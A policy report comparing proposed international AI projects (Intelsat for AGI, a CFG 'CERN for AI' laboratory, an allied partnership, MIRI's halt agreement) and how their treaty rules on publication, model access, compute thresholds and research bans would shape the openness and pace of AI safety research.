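# How a single international AI project would affect the openness and pace of safety research

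## What a single international AI project is and why its rules matter for safety research

In this report, an international AI project means a single AI development programme that several governments fund and oversee together. No such project exists. The idea is usually called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Chatham House, the London policy institute, says that governments founded CERN in 1954 to do research on a scale that no single country could afford. Advocates of an AI counterpart mostly have in mind frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. They argue that these models are too dangerous, and too expensive to study properly, to leave to competing companies.

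Safety research is work to make AI systems do what their developers intend, to detect when they do not, and to limit the resulting harm. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things at lower cost. The two overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. An international project could become the main employer of safety researchers, the owner of the models they study, and the authority that decides what they may publish. Its rules would then largely determine who does safety research and how.

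### Three forms of project

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts behind the phrase "CERN for AI". For safety research, it is enough to distinguish three kinds of project by what happens to private developers. A project can replace them, work beside them, or study only safety and leave the building of frontier models to them.

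Members of an exclusive international AI project ban comparable AI development outside it, so private developers of frontier models must join the project, shut down or work on less capable systems. Most proposals for managing AI risk through an international project take this form, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a collection of research notes on artificial general intelligence (AGI). One note in the series argues for limiting only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability of AI systems to do AI research, and promoting helpful ones such as forecasting. Its author is unsure that developers can separate the two.

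A ban also raises the problem of covert projects, which would develop AI in secret from the parties to the agreement forbidding it. Such a project would benefit from stolen model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because whoever holds them can run and alter the model. It would also benefit from algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better. Physical security does little to protect these secrets, since people can carry many of them in memory. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, therefore suggests dividing such knowledge among the staff, so that one leaker can reveal only part of it. He wants to test this first, because too much division might make it impossible to win outsiders' trust. Security rules like this would determine what safety researchers could tell their own colleagues, apart from any limits on publishing.

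A shared laboratory works alongside private developers. Governments pool money, computing power and staff for research that no company would pay for, while the companies keep their own models and publication policies. Over time, such a project can move towards the exclusive form. Brundage's plan starts with companies and countries cooperating on secure chips and data centres, goes on to joint safety research, and only then pools the work on capabilities. By that stage the project would be the leading developer, although he expects it to complement private companies rather than replace them entirely. Publication rules that suited the early stages might not suit the later ones.

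A safety-only institute builds no frontier models. Chatham House says one could supply things that companies have little reason to pay for, such as common tests of model robustness, auditing tools, and datasets for finding harmful biases. As an intergovernmental body, it would also be better shielded from political pressure than a national laboratory. But it would depend on companies for access to their models and training data. Its researchers might be further from the development of new systems and so learn of problems late. Companies might also fear that their models would leak.

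Chatham House and Brundage disagree about how much this dependence would hurt. Chatham House thinks access may matter less for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because such work may not need the latest models. Brundage considers the lack of access a real handicap and wants scientists around the world to be able to study the most capable systems. The answer depends largely on whether findings about an older model hold for a newer one, which researchers cannot check without access to the newer one.

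### What safety research needs, and who controls it

Safety research needs people, computing power, frontier models to study, and criticism by others.

Safety researchers are scattered across companies. Brundage points out that the best safety engineer in the world can currently help only one developer, which may not be the one with the most advanced system. Chatham House adds that a public institute would have to compete with private industry for researchers, some of whom would find it less attractive to work behind the frontier. A single project could put specialists from several companies to work on one system, but it could also lose those who dislike its rules or whose citizenship excludes them.

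Companies hold most large-scale computing power. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes a class of AI research that is too long-term for private venture capital and too demanding in computing and engineering for academic laboratories. Brundage estimates that each frontier developer has much less than half of the relevant computing power, so he thinks pooling it could make a large difference. Within a joint project, safety researchers would have to compete with the rest of the staff for the pooled computing power.

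Companies also decide who may study their models. When Chatham House wrote, shortly after the European Union finalised its AI Act, leading developers had promised to open their models to selected researchers, but the institute doubted that voluntary promises would mean much without regulation. These limits affected interpretability research, which Brundage found was done either inside the companies, on their best models, or outside them, on openly available models somewhat behind the best. Companies generally did not let competitors test their systems before release, although some of the people best able to find faults worked for those competitors.

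Criticism depends on the other three, and on what researchers disclose. For example, a safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. It is worth little until people with no stake in the conclusion have looked for flaws in it. They need to read it, and often need access to the model too. Commercial secrecy is currently an obstacle, and Chatham House notes that even the findings companies publish reach others after a delay. In an international project, the obstacle could instead be publication review, a check before release on whether a research result may be made public.

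An exclusive project would bring all four under one authority. This could help because former rivals could examine the same system, and the project could set up outside access once for everybody. But a researcher turned away by one company can currently apply to another, while one turned away by an exclusive project would have nowhere else to go. Any mistakes the project made about access or publication would affect the whole frontier. A safety-only institute carries less of this risk but also has less power to improve matters.

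### Four parts of openness

A project can be open in one respect and closed in another, so whether it would be "open" is too broad a question to answer.

| Part of openness | What outsiders receive | What it allows them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Published findings | The results of a study, for example that a safety method failed | Learn from the result, without being able to check it fully |
| Published methods and code | The procedure, software and data behind the result | Repeat the study on another model and look for errors |
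| Outside access | The ability of researchers who do not work for the developer to query, inspect or retrain its models | Test the developer's claims on the system itself |
| Public knowledge of the project | What the project is building, who controls it and how it takes decisions | Hold its leaders to account and judge whether they keep their promises |

A company can decide separately whether to publish its research and whether to let outsiders use its models. It can sell the use of a model to millions of people while publishing almost nothing about how the model was made, or publish a method in full while refusing outsiders any access to the model it tried the method on. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed making nearly all AI research public immediately while keeping model weights secret. This report calls the proposal total research transparency.

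Outside access comes in degrees. Putting questions to a model requires much less access than inspecting its internal workings, and retraining it requires more still. None of these has to involve handing over the weights. Brundage proposes providing access through specially designed software interfaces, visits to the project's sites, or both. He considers it essential to keep the weights secret, but thinks keeping the whole project secret would do harm. A hidden project would get too little outside criticism of its security design, and other countries might see it as an attempt to race ahead of them.

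### Two meanings of pace

"Faster safety research" can mean two things, and a project could achieve one without the other. Researchers could solve safety problems sooner than they otherwise would, or safety research could advance relative to capability research, so that solutions are ready before the models that need them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers need four years to solve a safety problem and that the models requiring the solution are five years away, which leaves a year to spare. If a single project doubled the speed of safety research and tripled that of capability research, the solution would take two years but the models would arrive after one year and eight months, so the solution would come four months late. If the project instead slowed safety research by a quarter and halved the speed of capability research, the solution would take five years and four months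 and the models ten years, leaving four years and eight months to spare despite the slower safety research.

Joint work and automated safety researchers would speed up safety research in the second step of Brundage's plan, and a long lead over any rival would let the project take its time when a problem needed it. In the third step, he expects capabilities to advance faster, because computing power would move from safety research to capability research and companies would combine algorithmic insights that now overlap only in part. His case therefore depends heavily on the order of the steps, and the project's leaders would have to resist moving to the third step early.

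The speeds of capability research and safety research also depend on each other. More capable models can do some of the safety research, and certain faults may appear only in more capable models, so slowing capability research affects safety research too.

### Where matters stand in late 2026

The official steps closest to an international project are talks, declarations and one planned European laboratory.

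The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI on 25 and 26 September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' statements, which largely agree except on the name: Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "AI Dialogue". Under both, the two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, the Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the agenda item closest to safety research, but comparing test practices involves much less cooperation than running a laboratory together, and Bessent expected the two countries to keep competing.

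President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the presidents also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A joint project would require the two countries to share computing power, but US policy on sharing it was becoming more restrictive.

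Other governments have concentrated on oversight. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call, with 22 endorsements, for mandatory testing and for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The call is not binding and creates no agency (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026), and neither the United States nor China signed it. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published on 10 November, states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. This premise supports an international project, but it supports much looser cooperation equally well. The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary domestic measure, which the Associated Press described as an agreement by leading technology firms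 to police themselves.

Europe has gone furthest towards a shared laboratory. On 2 December Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The Élysée says the first phase has resources of more than €1 billion, including €800 million over five years from private partners. The countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, equal to about 11,400 processors running continuously.

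According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, a consortium of states will own EFAI's non-profit laboratory, which will hire the researchers and choose the projects. Operations are due to begin in the second quarter of 2027. EFAI does not replace or restrict any private developer. Libnanews lists models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for science among the planned subjects, but not safety research. The founders promise open science and hope for start-up companies, but they have not yet set the terms for releasing results, models or weights. Those terms will affect the openness of research more than the promise will.

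The Commission's separate RAISE scheme (Resource for AI Science in Europe) collects pledges of models, computing power and training for scientists. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the French developer Mistral among the first contributors. CERN takes part through a partnership with Mistral to build a large physics model. RAISE widens access to AI tools, but it is not a joint programme to develop frontier models.

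### Near variants and kinds of evidence

Much of the literature deals with arrangements that resemble an international project but differ in ways that affect research. Some authors discuss a project run by the United States alone, or by Western countries. Others propose a halt to frontier development, or joint regulation of many companies. Forethought's preferred plan, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, is a close variant of an international project. The United States would run the project day to day, and other countries would have a say in only a few decisions.

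Conclusions about one variant do not easily carry over to another. A US-only project would face foreign rivals and so have a strong reason to keep its methods secret. A project that included those rivals would have less reason for secrecy, though theft and covert projects would still be risks. Under a halt, safety researchers would have time but no new frontier models to study. Under joint regulation, they would have many possible employers and many places to ask for access to models. Anyone making a claim about "centralised" AI development therefore needs to specify which arrangement they mean.

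Because no international AI project has operated, all evidence about its effect on safety research is indirect. Draft treaties and institutional designs show which rules people have considered, but not whether governments would keep to them. Arguments and formal models show which conclusions follow from which assumptions, but the conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions. Controlled experiments can test whether disclosure or access causes an effect, but they usually involve small tasks and short periods. Natural experiments, in which an outside event changed the rules for only some researchers, cover real careers over years, but often in fields far from AI. Histories of secret weapons programmes and of open laboratories such as CERN show how whole institutions behaved, but many causes shaped each outcome, and the technology was unlike AI. The current practice of AI companies is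 the baseline for judging a project, but it may change considerably before any government builds one.

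## What draft treaties and designs say about research and publication

No government has negotiated a treaty for an international AI project, but several authors have worked out what one might contain. The closest to a legal text is the plain-English treaty attached to William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). It is for Intelsat for AGI, an exclusive project that members would own in shares. Two reports for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, plan a shared European laboratory. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) sets out its main features, and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) designs its organisation.

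Two other papers consider US-led projects. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the US government, its allies and AI companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a project run by the US government alone, but an international project could adopt many of the same safeguards.

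These are early drafts. MacAskill expects many of his specifics to be wrong, and the CFG team calls its blueprint a starting point after five months of research. A missing rule may therefore be an oversight, but if governments signed the text as it stands, the effect on safety researchers would be the same as if the rule had been left out deliberately.

### Research that members would ban elsewhere

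Under MacAskill's treaty, a member country would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (the basic calculations used in training). It would also have to accept oversight so that the project could verify that the model was not becoming able to automate AI research to a meaningful degree. The 10²⁷ threshold is 50 times the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Belfield gives for training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. The project could change the threshold as algorithms improve.

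The threshold applies to training runs, not to ideas or papers, whereas the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would restrict some research directly. Under the threshold, a university group could devise a test for deception, try it on a small model and publish the result without approval. But training a very large model for a safety study, for instance to find out whether different training data made it more honest, would need approval. The condition on automation could also restrict safety work. An AI system that designs safety experiments, writes the code and interprets the results has most of the skills that capability research requires, so outside safety teams might have to rely on the project's own systems for automated help.

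The three versions of the ban in MacAskill's note differ in strength. In the summary, members ban all frontier training runs outside the project. In the detailed proposal, they stop training frontier models for AI research and development. The treaty text allows large runs with approval. A company training a frontier model purely to study its safety would have to stop under the summary, might be able to continue under the detailed proposal, and could apply for permission under the treaty.

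Belfield cites an earlier exclusive plan, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023 and which would have a single secure facility for advanced AI. His own partnership would move toward exclusivity gradually, starting with a pilot project alongside private developers. If that went well, the remaining private and national projects could join, and manufacturers could sell the most advanced chips mainly or only to the partnership for a period. Restricting chip sales would not require anyone to judge the purpose of each experiment, so it would affect safety and capability researchers alike.

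Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the US government might achieve something similar at home under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president some control over the distribution of materials essential to national defence. The Act's reach is disputed. The CFG laboratory, by contrast, would work with private companies and leave them to develop their own models.

### Who would decide what to publish

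MacAskill's treaty has no article on publishing research. It lists the decisions that need two-thirds of the votes, including which company to hire as developer, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and whether to transfer intellectual property to a company. A simple majority decides everything else, presumably including publication. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could then approve or block a paper even if every other member disagreed.

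The governing board is unlikely to read individual papers. The project would contract AI development to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the board might leave publication decisions to them. But the project would own the resulting intellectual property, including the models, so the contractors would need to know what they could disclose. The board would have to decide who reviews papers, on what grounds and how quickly, and whether researchers may appeal.

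Publication could still come under the two-thirds rule indirectly. Some members might call publishing a training method in full a transfer of intellectual property, because it lets every company use the method. The treaty also requires two-thirds of the votes for a responsible scaling policy, a set of safeguards that tighten as models become more capable, and members could write publication rules into it. They could also amend the treaty. The other shareholders hold only 48% of the votes, so none of this could happen without US consent. The treaty is interim, but members would not have to replace it until 2045, or until five years after AGI is developed if that came sooner.

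Security concerns would make the board cautious about publishing. The treaty defines "secure" AI as models that even a state could not steal through a cyberattack. A detailed safety paper might reveal how the project trains its models, and the treaty does not require the board to weigh that risk against the needs of outside researchers.

In their CFG paper, Petropoulos and colleagues make openness the default and allow secrecy only for a security reason. They think that hiding information without one could be grounds for ending a programme. They would still keep research closed in programmes likely to produce sensitive results, such as advances in cybersecurity that attackers could also use.

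The project's leaders would sort programmes into open and sensitive after a three-month trial period, before the main work began. In-house teams would run the sensitive programmes, with very limited outside collaboration. Sorting whole programmes takes much less effort than reviewing every paper, but it is less precise. A sensitive programme may produce a harmless and useful safety finding, and an open one may produce something dangerous. Programmes would run for five to seven years, so a sorting mistake could last a long time unless the leaders revisited it.

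Representatives of the member countries, advised by independent experts, would approve major decisions about releasing models and leave daily decisions to the executive director. A separate expert board, protected from management influence, would audit the laboratory and publish part of its findings. This would give outsiders some way to learn whether the leaders were using secrecy sparingly, without seeing the secret work.

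In Belfield's partnership, the US government would make the final decisions after notifying or consulting allies and companies. He still expects more scrutiny than in a purely national project, because participants who pay for the work will want evidence about it and can withdraw. The partners would have to tell one another when a large training run was due and how much computing power and what data it would use. They could also give rival states redacted risk assessments. But these disclosures would be between governments, and an independent researcher might see none of them.

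Belfield expects the rules needed to protect such a project from foreign intelligence services to hurt recruitment and retention severely and to slow research and development. Staff might need permission to travel to scientific conferences, and they might work in windowless secure rooms without their own devices or ordinary collaboration software. Some posts might be open only to citizens. He also warns that secrecy can leave factual errors unchallenged, as happened in the Cold War when Americans wrongly feared that they had fallen behind in bombers and missiles. He proposes a strong internal culture of debate, protection for whistleblowers, and oversight by Congress and the courts as remedies.

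Hastings-Woodhouse deals with the same problem in more detail. Drawing on interviews with experts, she proposes seven safety features: channels for escalating information, rules for pausing, a board with binding authority, internal audit and risk monitoring, a geopolitics division, a project to develop ways of verifying international agreements, and a plan for automated research. Technical teams would report on their models to the project's leaders, its internal auditors and a separate risk-monitoring team. They would do so at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective computing power (which also counts gains in algorithmic efficiency), and whenever a model showed a capability from an agreed list.

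For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a US government system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed about a risk could stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue their case, and the process would have to end in a decision. These channels could bring bad news to the leaders of a closed project faster than a journal article would, but they would not give the finding to outside researchers, who might repeat the experiment or spot a mistake.

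### What outside researchers could study

Under MacAskill's treaty, countries in good standing could buy the right to query whichever models the project chose to offer. To be in good standing, a country must not have attacked a member or trained models above the threshold without permission. Researchers would therefore lose access if their government broke either rule, however useful their work.

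Under the treaty, outsiders would get deeper access than this only if the weights were released, which takes two-thirds of the votes. The nine founding members would own 67% of the shares, with 52% for the United States and 15% for the other eight together, so they would just reach two-thirds if they all agreed. The other 33% is split between countries in good standing (10%) and later buyers (23%), who may include companies without voting rights.

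The treaty text is unclear about whether company shares count towards the total. If they do not, and companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 78, exactly two-thirds, and could decide alone whether to release weights. MacAskill's main proposal prevents this by also requiring the consent of two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine), but the treaty omits that condition. Researchers hoping to study the weights would therefore have good reason to care which version governments sign.

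Petropoulos and colleagues would link access to how dangerous each model is. The laboratory would release its early models openly. Once a model was too dangerous for that, qualified firms could license the weights in return for funding research. For the most dangerous models, the laboratory would keep the weights and run the models for customers. Outside researchers could therefore inspect and retrain the early models, but might only be able to query the most capable ones. Academic groups have little money to offer, so they could struggle to get access to the licensed models unless the laboratory created a separate research licence.

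The earlier CFG report has a similar difficulty with interpretability. Juijn and colleagues divide the laboratory into two security tiers. The lower tier, for most of the research, needs to stop only amateurs and opportunistic attackers. The upper tier has to withstand criminal groups, insiders and most operations by leading state agencies. The report gives interpretability as an example of open, lower-tier work, but places models that pass certain risk thresholds in the upper tier. A researcher who wants to publish on the inner workings of a dangerous model therefore needs both access to the upper tier and the openness of the lower one. The laboratory could clear selected results for release, or confine open interpretability research to weaker models and hope that the findings carry over to stronger ones.

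Belfield suggests two ways to give users in participating countries access to the model. They could query it through a central service, or licensed bodies in each country could hold copies of the weights and adapt them for local use. Inspectors would monitor the licensed bodies for copying and for retraining that gave the model dangerous abilities. Safety researchers sometimes retrain a model in this way to find out what an attacker could make it do. They would need an explicit exemption, or inspectors might shut down experiments that test whether a safeguard works.

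### How much of the work would be safety research

Petropoulos and colleagues would reserve at least 25% of the laboratory's spending on computing power and staff for foundational research on making AI robust, reliable and transparent. They fear that resources would otherwise shift towards quick results and immediate applications. Juijn and colleagues offer some support for this concern in the earlier CFG report. They write that OpenAI failed to give its Superalignment safety team the computing power it had publicly promised, because the company considered capability work more urgent.

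The minimum would be large in absolute terms. Juijn and colleagues planned for 400,000 AI chips, in 200,000 Nvidia units, and a staff of 3,000. A quarter of those resources would be 100,000 chips and, at average pay, 750 people. By comparison, the European Future AI Initiative is due to have the equivalent of about 11,400 chips for all its research.

But the 25% would not all go to safety research as most safety researchers understand it. The category includes interpretability and systems with mathematical guarantees on their behaviour, as well as better reasoning and fewer false statements, which would also make the models more capable and easier to sell. It also leaves out some safety work, such as hardware that helps verify how people use AI chips. An auditor could check that the laboratory had met its target without learning whether safety research was keeping up with capability research.

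MacAskill's treaty defines safe models as ones that the project has tested extensively to minimise the risk of losing control of them, but it does not specify who does the testing or how much money they get. He relies more on time, because an exclusive project with a clear lead could pause for months during a dangerous period. He thinks even a pause that short would be hugely valuable. Whether safety researchers could make good use of it would depend on how many the project had already hired and how much computing power they could use.

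| Question | Intelsat for AGI | CFG laboratory | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is off limits outside? | Training above 10²⁷ operations without approval | Private developers continue their own work | Advanced chips may eventually go only to the partnership |
| Who decides on publication? | No article; presumably a simple majority, with 52% of votes held by the US | The leaders, who class each programme as open or sensitive | The US government has the final say on project decisions |
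| Who owns or uses the results? | The project owns them; transfer to a company takes two-thirds of votes | Open release, or licences to partner and spin-off companies | The US benefits most; allies and companies negotiate terms before joining |
| What can outsiders study? | Models by paid query; weights after a two-thirds vote | Weights of weaker models; mainly queries for the most dangerous | Models by query, or weights through licensed bodies |
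| What is set aside for safety? | No minimum share | At least 25% for foundational research | Risk assessments and tests before, during and after training |

### Departures from CERN's rule of publication

CERN's founding convention requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The AI projects that borrow its name would instead decide what to publish by judging the risk. The lower tier of the CFG laboratory would stay closest to CERN's rule, since most research there would be open and academics across Europe could use the laboratory's datasets. The upper tier would hold the most capable models and some work on cyberdefence and intelligence gathering, and its security rules would also protect improvements to algorithms. The laboratory would therefore depart furthest from CERN's rule on the models that safety researchers have most reason to examine.

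Money is a second reason for the difference. RAND assesses its five concepts of a "CERN for AI" with Porter's five forces, a business-strategy tool for analysing an organisation's rivals, possible new competitors, suppliers, customers and substitutes. CERN does not sell its discoveries, so these forces have little bearing on what it publishes. The CFG laboratory would earn income from licences and running models for customers, and a method that gave its models an advantage would lose commercial value if published. Its leaders could therefore have a financial motive for secrecy even without a security reason, which makes the outside audits more important.

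Belfield's partnership is, by his own account, the furthest from CERN. CERN has no significant military applications and has brought rival states together, whereas he considers a joint US–Chinese project on frontier AI neither feasible nor desirable. He prefers to compare his partnership with the F-35 fighter programme. Countries in that programme are divided into three tiers, partly according to how much they paid, and their tier determines how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft. If an AI project shared research results the same way, even scientists in a member country might not see all of them.

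### Whether a research centre needs powers of enforcement

MacAskill's case for an exclusive project implies an objection to a research centre that cannot restrain anyone. He thinks most of the benefit comes from a monopoly on developing AGI, combined with limits on the power of the leading country. If a centre without a monopoly published a good safety method, companies could ignore it because it delayed a release or made their models more expensive to run. A company that withholds computing power from its own safety team may be even less willing to adopt an outsider's method.

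Those who want the centre first reply that enforcement is of limited use while nobody knows how to make advanced AI trustworthy. Juijn and colleagues regard this as an unsolved scientific problem and argue that Europe cannot rely on regulation alone. They think companies mostly copy one another's strategies, so a public laboratory should run three to ten programmes on neglected approaches. Frazier also sees a need for research on AI risks and concludes that an international body would do it better than national or local ones. He draws lessons from CERN and from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments but cannot compel them to act on it.

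A lack of power can help a centre gather information. Juijn and colleagues propose a unit to collect reports of AI incidents and dangerous capabilities, independent of regulators so that companies have less reason to hide problems from it. A centre may also gain influence through the market. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes joint development by a group of "bridge powers" and argues that high-value industries need to be confident that AI is reliable before they adopt it widely. If customers preferred models built with the centre's methods, companies would have a commercial reason to use them.

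This reply is convincing for safety methods that cost little or improve a product. It is much weaker for methods that slow a company down while its competitors carry on, and the objection holds for those. Customers will pay for an AI system that makes fewer mistakes in their accounts, but they have less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

Belfield's plan could combine the two positions. The pilot project would first demonstrate careful risk assessment and testing on a frontier model. Meanwhile, regulators could require companies to submit a safety case before a large training run, and governments could deny advanced chips to companies that refused. The pilot's methods could then become requirements for building any frontier model. Belfield warns that creating these institutions may take years or decades. Until the rules were in force, companies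 could keep ignoring findings that were expensive to apply. Starting with the ban would avoid that delay, but it would give a monopoly to an organisation that had not yet shown it could do good research or keep its promises to publish it.

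## Which research topics would be permitted

An exclusive project has to decide which AI research people outside it may still do. A ban on large training runs would not last long if outsiders could freely look for methods that gave the same results with far less computing power. But a ban on all AI research would end AI work on medical diagnosis and climate modelling, along with most safety research. Any workable rule falls between these extremes. The project also needs a similar rule for what its own staff may share, since it will probably want to keep secret whatever it considers too dangerous for outsiders to study.

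### Why safety research is hard to sort

Training from human feedback is a typical hard case. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Developers use this to make models refuse harmful requests. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give it as an example of a safety technique that also improves performance.

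Interpretability has a looser connection to capability. A single study could reveal what happens inside a model when it gives a false answer despite having the right information, which may help researchers detect deception. It could also identify parts of the model that contribute nothing, which may help them make it smaller and cheaper. Nobody can be sure beforehand what a study will find. Automated research is even harder to classify because safety and capability experiments require largely the same skills.

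Sorting research by its purpose would be simple, but companies could relabel capability research as safety research. Sorting it by effect would avoid that problem, but officials would have to predict what a finding will lead to. They could wait for test results, but many safety tests partly measure general ability, and a score that always rises with general ability is weak evidence that the research behind it improves safety. Suppose, for illustration, that a model scores 60% on a test of truthfulness and a larger model scores 80% only because it has learned more facts. If a new training method also raises the smaller model's score to 80%, the method may have made the model more honest or only better informed. To find out, reviewers would need to check whether its scores on ordinary knowledge tests also rose.

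### The case for restricting research as well as computing power

The most detailed draft rules are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. The paper proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Nobody would build more capable general models during the halt, which might last decades. The halt is therefore not an international project, although the paper suggests a jointly monitored project as one of the conditions for ending it. An exclusive project could apply much the same rules to outsiders.

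Members would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the threshold in MacAskill's treaty, and monitor those above 10²². Scher and colleagues argue that these limits would weaken every year unless members also restricted research. They rely on a historical estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, after five years a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that had originally required 243 times as many, or about 2.4 × 10²⁶.

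To hold capabilities at the original level, members would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10²¹ operations, which is below the point where monitoring begins. They would also have to monitor much smaller clusters. The agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips unmonitored, partly because such a cluster would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After five years of progress at this rate, a cluster that size could reach the same capabilities in three days.

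The conclusion depends heavily on how fast the computing requirement falls. If it fell sixfold each year, after five years the limit would allow what now takes 7,776 times as much computing, and the 16 chips would need a little over two hours. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the MIRI Technical Governance Team in December 2025, examines how fast developers can match capabilities that others have already reached. At 60 times a year, the multiple would be about 780 million, though that pace should not be expected to last five years. A more useful measure is the time until an unmonitored run could match one that is now prohibited, which requires a hundredfold improvement. That would take about four years and two months at 3 times a year, two years and seven months at 6 times, and a little over 13 months at 60 times.

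Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut computing needs by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. They also worry that approaches other than today's machine learning might need so little computing that limits on chips would not stop them.

All these calculations assume that progress will continue at the rate of years when researchers could freely work on better methods and had more and more chips to test them on. Limits on chips might slow that work even without a ban on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026), a follow-up by the agreement's lead author, cites evidence that several of the most important improvements have different benefits at small and large scales, so researchers need large experiments to confirm them. But it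 also cites a study that found developers needed fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Limits on chips would therefore slow some algorithmic research but leave much of the rest unaffected.

Scher informally guesses that making the research illegal would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, then at 10% of the effort the limit would be worth about 1.7 times as much after five years, instead of 243 times. The real figure could be higher, because the remaining researchers might choose the most promising ideas, and a single discovery as large as the transformer would exceed 1.7 times. Even a widely violated ban could make a computing limit last considerably longer.

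The argument is weaker for an exclusive project than for a halt. Under a halt, members need to keep everybody below a fixed level of capability. A project that keeps improving its own models can let outsiders improve theirs too, as long as they stay well behind. It would need to restrict outsiders' research only when their models came close to being able to cause a catastrophe, so it could leave safety researchers more freedom than the MIRI agreement does.

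### What the MIRI agreement restricts

Article VIII of the agreement restricts research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make violations harder to detect. This includes methods for training general-purpose AI that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computing needed. It also includes ways of training models outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, remains permitted if it does not advance general abilities.

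An earlier draft, *Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It, was broader. It restricted all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and any improvement to frontier models' methods that raised capabilities or efficiency. The newer wording leaves more room for safety research, because a method that made a model slightly more useful would no longer be restricted automatically. But the newer draft does not define "significantly" or "dramatically", so much depends on how officials interpret them.

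Article VIII does not mention safety research, so such work would have no explicit protection. Whether a study is permitted depends on its likely effect on AI capabilities, whatever its authors intended. Yet Scher and colleagues want members to use the halt for alignment research, which seeks to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They suggest that members might end the halt only after researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems.

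A Research Controls division, with one representative from each member country, would sort restricted research into controlled and banned work. Governments would monitor controlled research. Nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish banned research. Researchers could ask the division to explain or move a boundary, but only governments could use the agreement's formal dispute procedure.

The boundary between permitted and prohibited research could also change quickly. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the agreement's technical body could make a change that takes effect immediately and lasts 30 days. Keeping the change would require approval from the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus. A safety team might therefore have to stop work at once, then be allowed to resume a month later because one of the two countries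 had refused to confirm the change.

Training runs above 10²² operations would need separate written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would first confirm that the code used only methods on a whitelist kept by the technical body. The technical body may want evidence from a large model before listing a new safety method, but researchers could not try the method on a large training run until it was listed. They could gather some evidence from smaller runs, which need no approval. MIRI's *Summary* compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so many academic groups work at this scale anyway. But smaller runs would not reveal faults that appear only after larger ones.

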